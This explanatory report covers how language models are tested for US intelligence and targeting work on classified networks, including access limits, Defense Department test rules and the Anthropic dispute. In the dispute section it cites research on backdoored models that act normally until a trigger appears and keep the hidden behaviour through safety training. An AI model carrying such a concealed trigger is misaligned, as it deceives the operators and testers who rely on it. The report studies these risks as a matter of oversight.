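# Evaluating language models for intelligence analysis and targeting support under classification constraints

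## What language models do in intelligence and targeting, and what their developers cannot see

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to continue a passage plausibly. This lets it summarise documents, translate, answer questions and draft reports. American intelligence agencies and armed forces have used such models since 2024, some of them on classified networks, where they help people write intelligence assessments and propose targets for military strikes. The companies that trained the models see almost none of this work, and outsiders see even less. Products are ordinarily tested by watching people use them and counting the mistakes, but here only agency and military staff can do that, and they have other duties.

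The developer is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Google, xAI or Anthropic. An integrator is a contractor that builds the model into software. The best-known example is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System gives military staff a shared picture of the battlefield and tools for planning strikes. The operator is the military or intelligence organisation that uses the software. In the United States this is usually an intelligence agency or the Defense Department, which officials and court papers have called the Department of War since a 2025 executive order.

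### The analyst's work

An intelligence analyst starts with a question, such as whether a neighbouring state is preparing to move missiles to its border. Collectors supply raw reporting, including intercepted messages, satellite images, accounts from human sources and foreign newspapers. The analyst then decides how much weight to give each item. An informant may be repeating a second-hand story or have a motive to mislead, and two reports that seem to confirm each other may originate with the same person. The analyst next compares the explanations that the evidence leaves open, then writes an assessment that gives a judgement and states how confident the analyst is. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their sources, express uncertainty, consider alternatives and argue logically. The minister or commander who reads the assessment rarely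 sees the raw reporting behind it.

Nearly all intelligence and targeting work consists of text, and language models can be used in any part that does. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic expected the government to use Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis first among the ways agencies were already using Claude in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

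In intelligence work, language models are mostly good at condensing and redrafting text. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a handbook and a mission report. It did so well, and it kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. A few summaries are limited evidence, and the model they used is now several generations old. Still, analysts short of time will turn to models for summaries first, and the risk is that an analyst who reads only the summary won't learn what the model left out.

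### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. For targets that move or appear briefly, American forces divide the cycle into six steps. Staff *find* a possible target, *fix* its position and identity, and *track* it. To *target* it, they choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, and get legal advice and a commander's approval. Then they *engage* (strike) the target and *assess* what the strike did.

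Computer vision entered this cycle well before language models. Project Maven, which the Defense Department started in 2017, trained software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. Such software draws a box on an image and attaches a label and a score, and a person can check the label by looking at the image. A language model produces text, such as a translated intercept, a summary of everything on file about a building, a ranked list with reasons, or a draft set of strike options. Checking this text requires going back to the documents behind it, because errors in it read as smoothly as accurate statements.

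In practice the two technologies work in series. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a critic of military AI, described a chain of different algorithms, each feeding the next, so that an early error carries into later steps. Rosen and Anderson-Samways work through an invented example in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask a system for targets in their area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list with sources, confidence levels and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The revised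 option uses a bomb with a larger blast radius, and the officer, the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

Vision software may have found the vehicles in that story. A language model could have handled the conversations, posts, ranking, explanation and redrafted options, which covers most of *find*, *fix* and *target*. People made every decision. A decision-support system supplies information, options or recommendations and leaves the choice to a person, while an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, insists that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Khlaaf considers the distinction superficial when a person under time pressure approves whatever the software recommends.

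It is harder to establish how much of this happens in real operations. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude during the bombardment of Iran for purposes including "target identification". The phrase could mean anything from summarising reports about a site to putting the site on a target list.

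### The classification barrier

To read classified material in the United States, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust someone with information up to a given level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). Need to know is narrower and means that the person's job requires the particular information, so a cleared analyst who works on Korean missiles has no right to browse files on Iranian ports.

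An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet. Data enters through controlled transfers and leaves only after review. When a member of the public asks a chatbot a question, it goes to servers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can log it, study complaints and look for patterns in the failures. On an air-gapped network, a copy of the model runs on servers inside the boundary, and the developer doesn't receive this information. The classification rules and air-gapped networks together form the classification barrier, which keeps data, prompts, outputs and test results from anyone without both clearance and a need to know.

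A security clearance does not guarantee that a developer can see how its model is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company still could not see any of the prompts that the Defense Department sent to Claude.

### Who can see what

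To judge a model's answer, a tester needs six separate things. The *weights* are the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. The *system instructions* are standing orders, usually hidden from the user, that set the model's role and rules. The *prompt* is the user's request. *Retrieved documents* are files that the software fetches and gives the model along with the prompt. The *output* is the model's answer, and the *ground truth* is the correct answer that a tester could score it against.

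The table shows the usual arrangement for a closed commercial model on a classified network. The developer's column follows the court record on Anthropic where the record covers it. The other columns are inferences from who runs the software and who holds the clearances.

| | Developer | Integrator | Operator | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Holds the original; cannot reach or alter the deployed copy | Connects to a copy; rarely able to inspect it | Controls access to a copy and can test its behaviour | No, unless the developer publishes them |
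| System instructions | Its own defaults; probably not those added inside | Often writes them | Yes, on request | No |
| Prompts | No | Cleared staff with need to know | Yes | No |
| Retrieved documents | No | Cleared staff with need to know | Yes, within each user's permissions | No |
| Outputs | Only what users pass back | Cleared staff with need to know | Yes | Only through leaks or declassification |
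| Ground truth | No | Seldom | Sometimes, often late | Only for public events |
| Later outcomes | No | Seldom | In part, often in another unit's files | Press and investigators' accounts |

The evidence for the developer's column comes largely from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He says the company's role ends when it hands over the model. The deployed copy is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Cloud providers and the Department test each new model before they approve it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told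 the federal appeals court in Washington much the same.

Anthropic had an interest in giving this description, since the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage operations. But the government didn't contradict Ramasamy, though it had good reason to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the lack of access as undisputed, and the Department's lawyers relied on his account of the testing in their own argument. Amodei's public remarks are also consistent with the description. When Bloomberg News asked him whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on an Iranian school on the first day of the war, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

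OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February 2026, which The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help staff use the system. An engineer there with the right clearance could see prompts and outputs. It is unclear whether that engineer would be allowed to tell colleagues at headquarters anything useful, and the government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but they do not yet include those companies' contracts for classified networks, so its absence means little.

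All four original contracts, those with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, also allow the Department to give developers benchmark datasets for the Department's use cases and briefings on missions and threats. They require the developers to brief the Department on model performance. A developer might therefore have a sample of realistic test questions without ever seeing a live query. How much of this sharing took place is not public.

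### What is deployed, and the quarrel over limits

Claude was, by public accounts, the first language model inside classified systems. Scientific American reports that it arrived in late 2024, on a Palantir platform cleared up to Secret. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In December the Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026.

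GenAI.mil and Maven are easy to confuse, but they are on different sides of the classification barrier. The models on GenAI.mil are authorised at Impact Level 5, the Department's highest cloud level for sensitive but unclassified data, and the staff who use them mostly plan, draft policy and handle logistics. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing. Such testing checks whether a system leaks data or lets intruders in, not whether its summaries are accurate.

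The dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the Department asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued partly on grounds of reliability, writing to the Department that the limits came from what Anthropic knew of its models' edge cases and failure modes, and that Claude could not dependably carry out autonomous killing. On appeal, Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the Department may choose its contractors but objected to punishment for taking a public position.

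The Department argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that a supplier's terms of service must not add limits beyond the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memorandum that such terms amounted to an operational veto. He added that the Department would be running a "black box" that a hostile company might have filled with hidden biases or backdoors. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk.

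Two courts then disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in the Northern District of California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract could make it unreliable for military operations. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that on this reading a company needs no hostile intent to count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson made the same point in dissent. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals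 court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

By the summer, the government had stopped arguing in the litigation that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that it might deliver a poisoned new one. Lin observed that the administrative record contained no discussion of the Department's ability to test each model before deployment, or of why such tests would miss hidden biases. That criticism was fair, but the government's worry has some substance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to research in which models behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and kept the hidden behaviour through standard safety measures. The worry applies to every supplier, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect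 than any other black-box model.

In May 2026 the Department had agreements for classified work with a wider range of companies: OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, according to a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting in financialradars.netlify.app's *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes his evidence that the change went well: Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both.

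### Same name, different model

Those reports cover preference and speed, but they don't show whether the new models miss more intelligence reports, invent more sources or rank targets worse. Nobody can assume that findings about the old model still hold. Before the change, an officer using the Maven Smart System got text from Claude. Afterwards, the program had the same name but the text came from ChatGPT or Grok. If a unit had found in January that the system dropped an important caveat from 4% of its summaries, by the autumn that figure would have described a version of the system that no longer existed.

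The same thing happens on a smaller scale without any change of supplier. According to Ramasamy's declaration, nobody can patch a Claude model like ordinary software; the developer trains a new model, which replaces the old one completely. The Department aims to field new models within 30 days of their public release, which makes these replacements more frequent. A result such as "Maven passed" is therefore too little to act on, and each test result needs a label with the model and version, the system instructions, the document collection and the date.

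The model a researcher can buy may also differ from the one deployed on classified networks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Models for national security customers have different limits. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in the contract papers that sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's military models. OpenAI said the document was a draft it had rejected. A government lawyer confirmed it as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever account is right, a researcher who measures refusals on the public ChatGPT learns little about refusals on a classified network.

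### What a test has to measure

*Reliability* is how consistently a system gives correct outputs on a stated task under stated conditions. "Claude is reliable" is too vague to test, but one can test whether a given version, with given instructions, correctly reports who met whom in 95 of 100 intercepts, and does so again the next day. Johansson and Riihonen found inconsistency by accident when they repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day and its list of military documents worth summarising had changed for no apparent reason. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model can misread the same code word every time.

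*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its statements that prove true. Suppose a model attaches "80% likely" to fifty judgements about troop movements. If about forty prove true, the model is well calibrated at that level. If thirty do, only 60% were right, and the model is overconfident by twenty percentage points. A commander who relied on those figures would have taken more risk than intended, even though most of the judgements were right.

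A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. Khlaaf described one on Democracy Now!, drawing on an Associated Press investigation of Israeli operations in Gaza: software that translated intercepted Arabic mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", and people were put on a target list as a result. Someone caught the error in that instance. The cause, an ambiguous word with little context around it, will come up again, and a tester who knows about it can write a hundred sentences like this and count the mistranslations.

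*Ground truth* is the correct answer against which a tester scores an output, and intelligence work often lacks it. A tester can check whether a summary is faithful to the original report the same day, but must wait until June to score a prediction about whether a government will fall by then. If a strike has destroyed a building, testers may never learn whether it housed a headquarters, and the analysts who nominated it as a target may be the only people who ever offer an answer.

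*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it encounters in use. A model might do very well on English news articles about a conflict and then receive fragments of intercepted speech in a regional dialect, full of nicknames. It might learn to recognise an army that follows its own doctrine and then face one that has abandoned it. In most fields, complaints from users would alert the developer to the drop in quality, but on a classified network those complaints are also classified, so the developer may not see them.

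## What Defense Department rules and test guidance ask for

Because developers can't see how their models fail on a classified network, the Defense Department has to do most of the testing itself. Its rules and guidance set out a thorough process, with separate tests of the model, the software around it and the people who use it. But officials wrote them mostly for other kinds of AI, such as programs that label vehicles in photographs, and put off the detailed rules for generative AI, which includes language models.

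Test and evaluation is the Department's formal process for checking whether a system meets its requirements and works in its mission. *Developmental testing* takes place while engineers are still building the system and checks whether it meets its specification. *Operational testing* has ordinary users work with the system under realistic conditions. For software that summarises intelligence reports, developmental testers might count the names the summaries get wrong, while operational testers might check whether a tired watch officer who has read only the summaries reaches a sound judgement. Test agencies in the armed services run the operational tests, and a Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reviews the plans for programmes on an oversight list.

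Defense Department instructions and manuals set out binding requirements, while guidebooks give practitioners advice on how to meet them, according to webinar slides from CSIAC (2025), a Department information centre.

### The four CDAO frameworks

In May 2024, CDAO announced four frameworks for AI testing in *CDAO Test and Evaluation Strategy Frameworks* (CDAO, 2024). *Model* testing examines the AI model, its data and its algorithms. *Human systems integration* testing examines the system's users, including how much they trust it and how much mental effort it requires. *Systems integration* testing covers the connections to other software, including their security. *Operational* testing measures how the whole system performs in real-world scenarios.

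The categories matter because tests of one can miss faults in another. A model may summarise every report well when a tester pastes in the text, but testing the model alone would not reveal that the software around it cuts off long reports at page ten. Nor would it reveal that analysts skip a summary's warning about a weak source because it appears in small grey type at the bottom.

Among the subjects of model testing, CDAO lists data integrity, bias, resilience and drift, which is a gradual decline as the world departs from the data the model learned from. A copy of the model is only the start of what a tester needs to examine these things:

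- To measure *performance*, the tester needs realistic reports, the model's summaries of them and a correct answer for each.
- To judge the *data*, the tester has to know what the model learned from, and for a commercial model only the developer knows that.
- To judge the *context*, the tester has to know who will read the summaries and what they will decide, which the operator knows and may not be free to tell.
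- To check the *documentation*, the tester needs a written record of the model's limits and of earlier results, tied to the exact version in use.

On a classified network, no single organisation has all of this. The developer could describe the training data but has no reports to test on, while the operator has the reports but could not describe the training data.

### Developmental testing

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams that test AI during development. The guidebook acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, and a small change in the input can alter them. The models are often too complex and opaque to assess by inspection, and configurations change so quickly that a test result may already be out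 of date.

The office of the under secretary for research and engineering, USD(R&E), which published the guidebook, attributes part of the difficulty to a lack of theory. Engineers who have measured an aircraft's take-off run at two weights can estimate it for a weight in between because they know the physics. Machine learning has no comparable theory, so a tester who sees a model summarise a ten-page report and a twenty-page report correctly can't conclude that it will do the same for a fifteen-page report. The office therefore recommends repeated testing that continues after the system is in use.

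The guidebook's first remedy is to bring testers in early, while the design can still change. Testers should also help write requirements that someone can check. "Produces accurate summaries" is too vague to test, but a tester can count failures against a requirement such as "omits a stated doubt about the source in no more than two of 100 reports." Testers should also influence the plan for how people will use the system, since a summary that is good enough for deciding which reports to open first may have far too little detail for briefing a commander.

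It also recommends formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a system has some property. These will help less with language models than with other software. An engineer might prove that the program never displays a summary without a link to the original report, but proving that the summary is faithful would require a mathematical definition of faithfulness, and nobody has one that covers the prose of ordinary intelligence reports.

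The guidebook mentions large language models as an example of machine learning but defers issues specific to testing generative AI to future releases.

### Operational testing, and an exemption

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and contains the binding rules for operational tests of AI. The rules centre on a set of test cases that the developer never sees. Developers and testers first share one test set so that both measure the same thing. The testers then use an independent set that shares no items with the training data or the first set, because a model could otherwise score well simply from earlier exposure to the questions. The independent set must resemble real operations and include unfamiliar cases, and it should allow for faulty inputs.

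Classification helps here, because an agent's report written last week inside a secure network has never been on the public internet, so a commercial model can't have memorised it. The help is limited, though, because many intelligence reports quote newspapers and public statements that may well be in the model's training data. The 2025 contracts also let the Department give developers benchmark datasets. These could serve as the shared set but not as the withheld one, since developers would already have them.

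The manual requires much more than accuracy scores. Testers must find out whether users can predict what the system will do, interpret its output and react when it behaves unexpectedly. They must evaluate the model together with the software and people around it, and consider the consequences of its errors. The programme manager must set criteria in advance for when changes after fielding require a new test. Testers must also support monitoring of the fielded system, including ways to go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

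None of these requirements applies to a language model project, because the manual's second paragraph on scope excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The manual nonetheless lists hallucinations, meaning content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, among the hazards that test plans must allow for. A general instruction on operational testing and a companion manual on software presumably still cover language model systems, but neither is specific to AI.

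Because of the exclusion, the manual covers only part of a system like Maven, which combines both kinds of AI. It covers the vision software, which is the older kind of machine learning, but not the language model that might summarise the file on a building and rank it against others. The more detailed rules therefore apply to the part whose mistakes are easier to spot.

Deleting the exclusion wouldn't be enough to fix this, because Manual 5000.101 assumes that developers train a model for a particular military application and that testers can obtain the training data, the trained parameters and the training settings. A commercial language model is a general product with thousands of other customers. Its developer has strong commercial reasons to keep the training data secret, and few people in government could examine it all anyway. Testers will therefore have to rely much more on the model's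 behaviour, which requires more test cases and more cleared people to score them.

### The responsible AI toolkit

Two days after the manual took effect without covering generative AI, CDAO announced guidance on the technology in a new version of its responsible AI toolkit, which it had first released in November 2023. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* describes a set of questions, tools and records for use throughout a project's life. They are meant to keep projects in line with the Department's five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

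The toolkit's six stages spell SHIELD. The names are less clear than the work:

1. *Set foundations.* The team identifies the principles and rules that apply, and writes short "statements of concern" about what could go wrong.
2. *Hone operationalizations.* It turns those concerns into things it can measure.
3. *Improve and innovate.* It changes the design to reduce the risks.
4. *Evaluate status.* It checks whether the changes worked.
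5. *Log for traceability.* It records what it decided and why.
6. *Detect via continuous monitoring.* It watches the system in use for signs of decline.

A companion guide helps the team identify sources of risk. For each question, a responsibility chart shows who should do the work, who is accountable, and who should support, advise or be kept informed. This is sensible because a programme manager rarely knows enough to answer every question. The toolkit also lists more than 70 tools. Most are standard open-source software, but a team must still get them approved before using them.

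The generative version has the same structure. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) lists the additions as new and modified questions, 33 more tools and a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI suits the job. The prescreening guide is probably the most useful of these. If analysts only need to find every report that mentions a certain ship, an ordinary search will do it without the risk of invented content.

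### One project from intake to monitoring

Suppose a military command receives 400 intelligence reports each night and wants a language model to summarise them for the morning shift. The steps in this example come from the toolkit and the operational test manual.

At *intake*, the team works through the prescreening guide and defines the job. It decides that analysts may use the summaries to choose which reports to read first, but that nobody may cite a summary in an assessment. The developer knows roughly how well its model condenses text, but not what the reports look like or that some consist mostly of abbreviations.

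For the *risk assessment*, the team writes statements of concern, such as "The summary may leave out that the source had the information second-hand." The developer could have written that one, since language models are known to drop qualifications, but it can't estimate how often this would happen in these reports or how much harm it would do. If the summaries only set the reading order, an analyst will probably find the missing qualification an hour later, but if someone starts pasting the summaries into target files, the omission may go unnoticed.

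For the *test*, a cleared analyst takes 300 old reports and lists the key facts in each. The manual's measures include *precision*, the share of the model's statements that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the real facts that the model found. If a report contains ten key facts and the model's summary makes eight statements, of which seven match facts on the list and one is invented, precision is 7/8, or 87.5%, and recall is 7/10, or 70%.

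These measures come from classification tasks, such as finding vehicles in a photograph, and they fit summaries only roughly. Two summaries can both have 70% recall even if one omits three place names and the other omits the date, the location and the fact that the source has lied before. The team therefore has to decide which omissions are serious, and the analytic standards for intelligence writing are an obvious place to start. It then has to watch analysts use the complete system.

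In *monitoring*, the team checks a sample of summaries each week and records analysts' corrections. If a new unit starts sending reports in a different format and errors rise, the team needs to notice, switch to an earlier version if necessary, and test again.

The table marks what the developer can do with the access Anthropic described in court, without classified data or knowledge of how the model is used.

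| Stage | Item | Can the developer complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Decide whether generative AI suits the job | In part; it knows the model but not the job |
| Intake | Define users, purpose and tolerable errors | **No** |
| Intake | Describe the model's general limits | Yes |
| Risk | List what could go wrong | In part; it knows the common faults |
| Risk | Estimate how likely and how harmful each fault is | **No** |
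| Test | Describe the training data | Yes, if it is willing |
| Test | Build the withheld test set | **No**; it must not see the set |
| Test | Score summaries against the original reports | **No** |
| Test | Try the complete system with analysts | **No** |
| Monitoring | Notice changes in the incoming reports | **No** |
| Monitoring | Study the corrections that analysts make | **No**, unless someone passes them back |
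| Monitoring | Supply a replacement model | Yes, but the operator has to install it |

OpenAI's contract amendment allows a cleared company engineer to work inside the command, and that engineer could help with several of these. The command would still have to give the engineer access to the reports and free analysts from their normal work to write the reference answers.

### Which documents remain in force

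The test documents formally remained in place after the change of administration. In July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed Manual 5000.101 with its original date and no changes. The list was being updated, since it included a February 2026 manual on cyber testing, but the generative AI procedures had not yet appeared.

The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed the February 2025 guidebook in June 2026. CDAO still linked to its test frameworks in July, next to a programme that supplies software for testing models.

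| Document | Date | Binding? | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI toolkit | November 2023 | No | General AI questions |
| CDAO test frameworks | May 2024 | No | General AI questions |
| Manual 5000.101 | 9 December 2024 | Yes | Excluded until procedures mature |
| Generative AI toolkit | 11 December 2024 | No | Covered |
| Developmental test guidebook | February 2025 | No | Mostly left to future releases |

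A team that wants to test a language model properly can get help, but the binding rules written for AI don't require it to use any. The two toolkits are also less secure than their dates suggest, because in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with a new strategy that treats testing differently.

### Thirty days

Hegseth's six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), focuses on speed. He wants CDAO and its suppliers to be able to field new models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. He names test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and restrictions on data sharing. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

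The Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board, and his office also publishes the developmental test guidebook. The official responsible for advising on early testing can therefore help a project skip it. Congress has written some operational testing into law, which the board can't waive, but this is mainly for major acquisition programmes, and a language model bought as a service or a prototype may never count as one. The detailed procedures are in manuals, so the board can waive them.

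In the strategy memorandum, Hegseth tells CDAO to track how fast projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding decisions will depend mainly on usage and mission effect. He also orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which he means freedom from ideological tuning. He does not require anyone to report an error rate.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is more favourable to testing. It also calls for rapid adoption, but one of its four pillars is "assurance", and it requires rigorous testing for reliability as well as security. It replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25. It gave the Defense Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test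 methods for national security AI. That period ended on 3 October. If the methods cover language models in detail, they could fill the gap left by the operational test manual, though officials have to publish them only "where appropriate".

The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. Within the same 120 days, agencies were to start exchanging data and models across separate secure networks. This exchange could matter more than the test range, because an agency that has built 300 good test cases could share them with another that would otherwise start from scratch.

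Another provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The provision would allow a developer to study failures that an agency chose to share, but any repair would have to go through the agency.

Advocacy groups disagreed about the memorandum. ARI, an AI policy group, called it an important step and noted the planned test methods. EPIC, a privacy organisation, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of "lip service" to civil liberties. Its complaint was about rights more than accuracy. For testing, the memorandum improves on the January strategy, if agencies have the staff to carry it out.

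### Who is left to do the testing

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. He argued that redundant work in the office was slowing delivery of good systems to troops. A summary of the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) puts the expected savings at more than $300 million a year.

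The cut doesn't stop testing, because the armed services' own agencies still run the tests. But the director's office is responsible for Manual 5000.101, so it is the natural office to write the missing generative AI procedures. Its 46 people also have to oversee tests of ships, aircraft and missiles.

Outsiders will find it harder to tell how the office copes. In *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, Terrill (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had ended its public reports on weapons testing. Officials said the cuts to the office would save money, and critics warned of costly mistakes.

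Responsible AI work is also short of staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office chosen in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions, GAO finds*). The toolkit is of limited use if hardly anyone is available to help project teams answer its questions.

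*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, describes the House and Senate armed services committees' versions of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act. Both directed the Defense Secretary to bring in commercial AI, develop rules for governing it, and set up teams drawn from several offices to manage and assess models. Such a team could be valuable if it had the clearances and authority to run its own tests. A team that only reviewed other people's paperwork would depend on tests that the Department's binding AI rules don't currently require.

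### The case for speed, and what users can notice

Hegseth has a reasonable argument for hurrying. AI models improve quickly, so a model that spends a year in testing may be much worse than its public successor. Delaying a better model also does harm. Suppose the old summariser drops an important warning from 4% of its 400 nightly summaries, and a new one from only 2%. Delaying the new one would then mean eight more dropped warnings a night, or 720 over 90 days. Real users also find faults that testers never think of, and Hegseth wants their feedback within days.

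CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, partly supports this argument in a report on defence AI testing. It cautions that technical measures may not reflect performance in operations, which is a good reason to field systems early. It also recommends adapting test safety rules for AI-enabled systems, because a failure in an uncrewed vehicle doesn't endanger a crew. That reasoning applies poorly to targeting software, whose failures can endanger civilians near the target and soldiers who rely on the intelligence.

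User feedback works only for faults that users can see. Officers notice at once if a model is slow or refuses a request, but those who read only the summary can't notice that a warning is missing. A model that drops warnings may become more popular because its summaries are shorter, and usage figures would then make it look better. Without a test, nobody knows that the new model's rate of dropped warnings is 2%. If it is really 6%, the quick replacement adds eight dropped warnings a night while everyone believes that things have improved.

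Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, and that AI is now central to American warfighting. With AI used this much, a fault that nobody has tested for could put the wrong people on a target list unless someone happens to catch it, as happened with the mistranslated Arabic word for "payment" in Gaza. Failures also reduce trust. Radha Plumb, who headed CDAO when it released the generative AI toolkit, argued that leaders and troops have to trust these tools before the Department can adopt them faster. A unit that has acted on a report invented by a model may well refuse to use the next model, even if it is better.

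Much of this conflict is avoidable, because most of the work in a good test can be done before the new model arrives. Once the command has its 300 reports and reference answers, it only has to generate and grade 300 new summaries to test a replacement. If two people each spend 20 minutes on every summary, grading takes 200 hours, or one week for five analysts. Detecting small differences between models would take more reports, and watching analysts use the system would take longer. But a week of grading fits easily within 30 days and would catch a replacement that was much worse than the old model before the morning shift started to depend on it.

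## Benchmarks built from public and synthetic material

Researchers without a clearance can't use classified intelligence reports, so they test models on stand-in data, which is public, declassified or synthetic. Developers do the same. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method that anyone can use to compare models.

The scores measure different things. A model may *know* that the law protects hospitals from attack. It may be *willing* to mark a hospital on an image when someone asks for targets. It may have the *judgement* to suspect, from a sparse, contradictory file, that a building listed as a barracks has become a hospital. Operators need judgement most, and it is the hardest to test because someone has to know the sound answer.

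### Linking accounts and sorting people

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) contains the most detailed public tests of targeting skills. The company wanted to know how much its models could help people who misuse them for surveillance, but the tasks are also part of an intelligence agency's ordinary work of finding people of interest and establishing where they are.

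The first test has 200 tasks. In each, the model gets simulated social media content from several platforms and has to work out which accounts belong to the same person, then sort the people into categories such as targets of interest, their close associates and people irrelevant to the investigation. An AI pipeline wrote all the content, which concerns fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Of the tasks, 68 are easy, 68 medium and 64 hard, and the harder ones have more accounts and sparser evidence. Because the testers invented the people, they know who owns every account, which real investigators may never find out.

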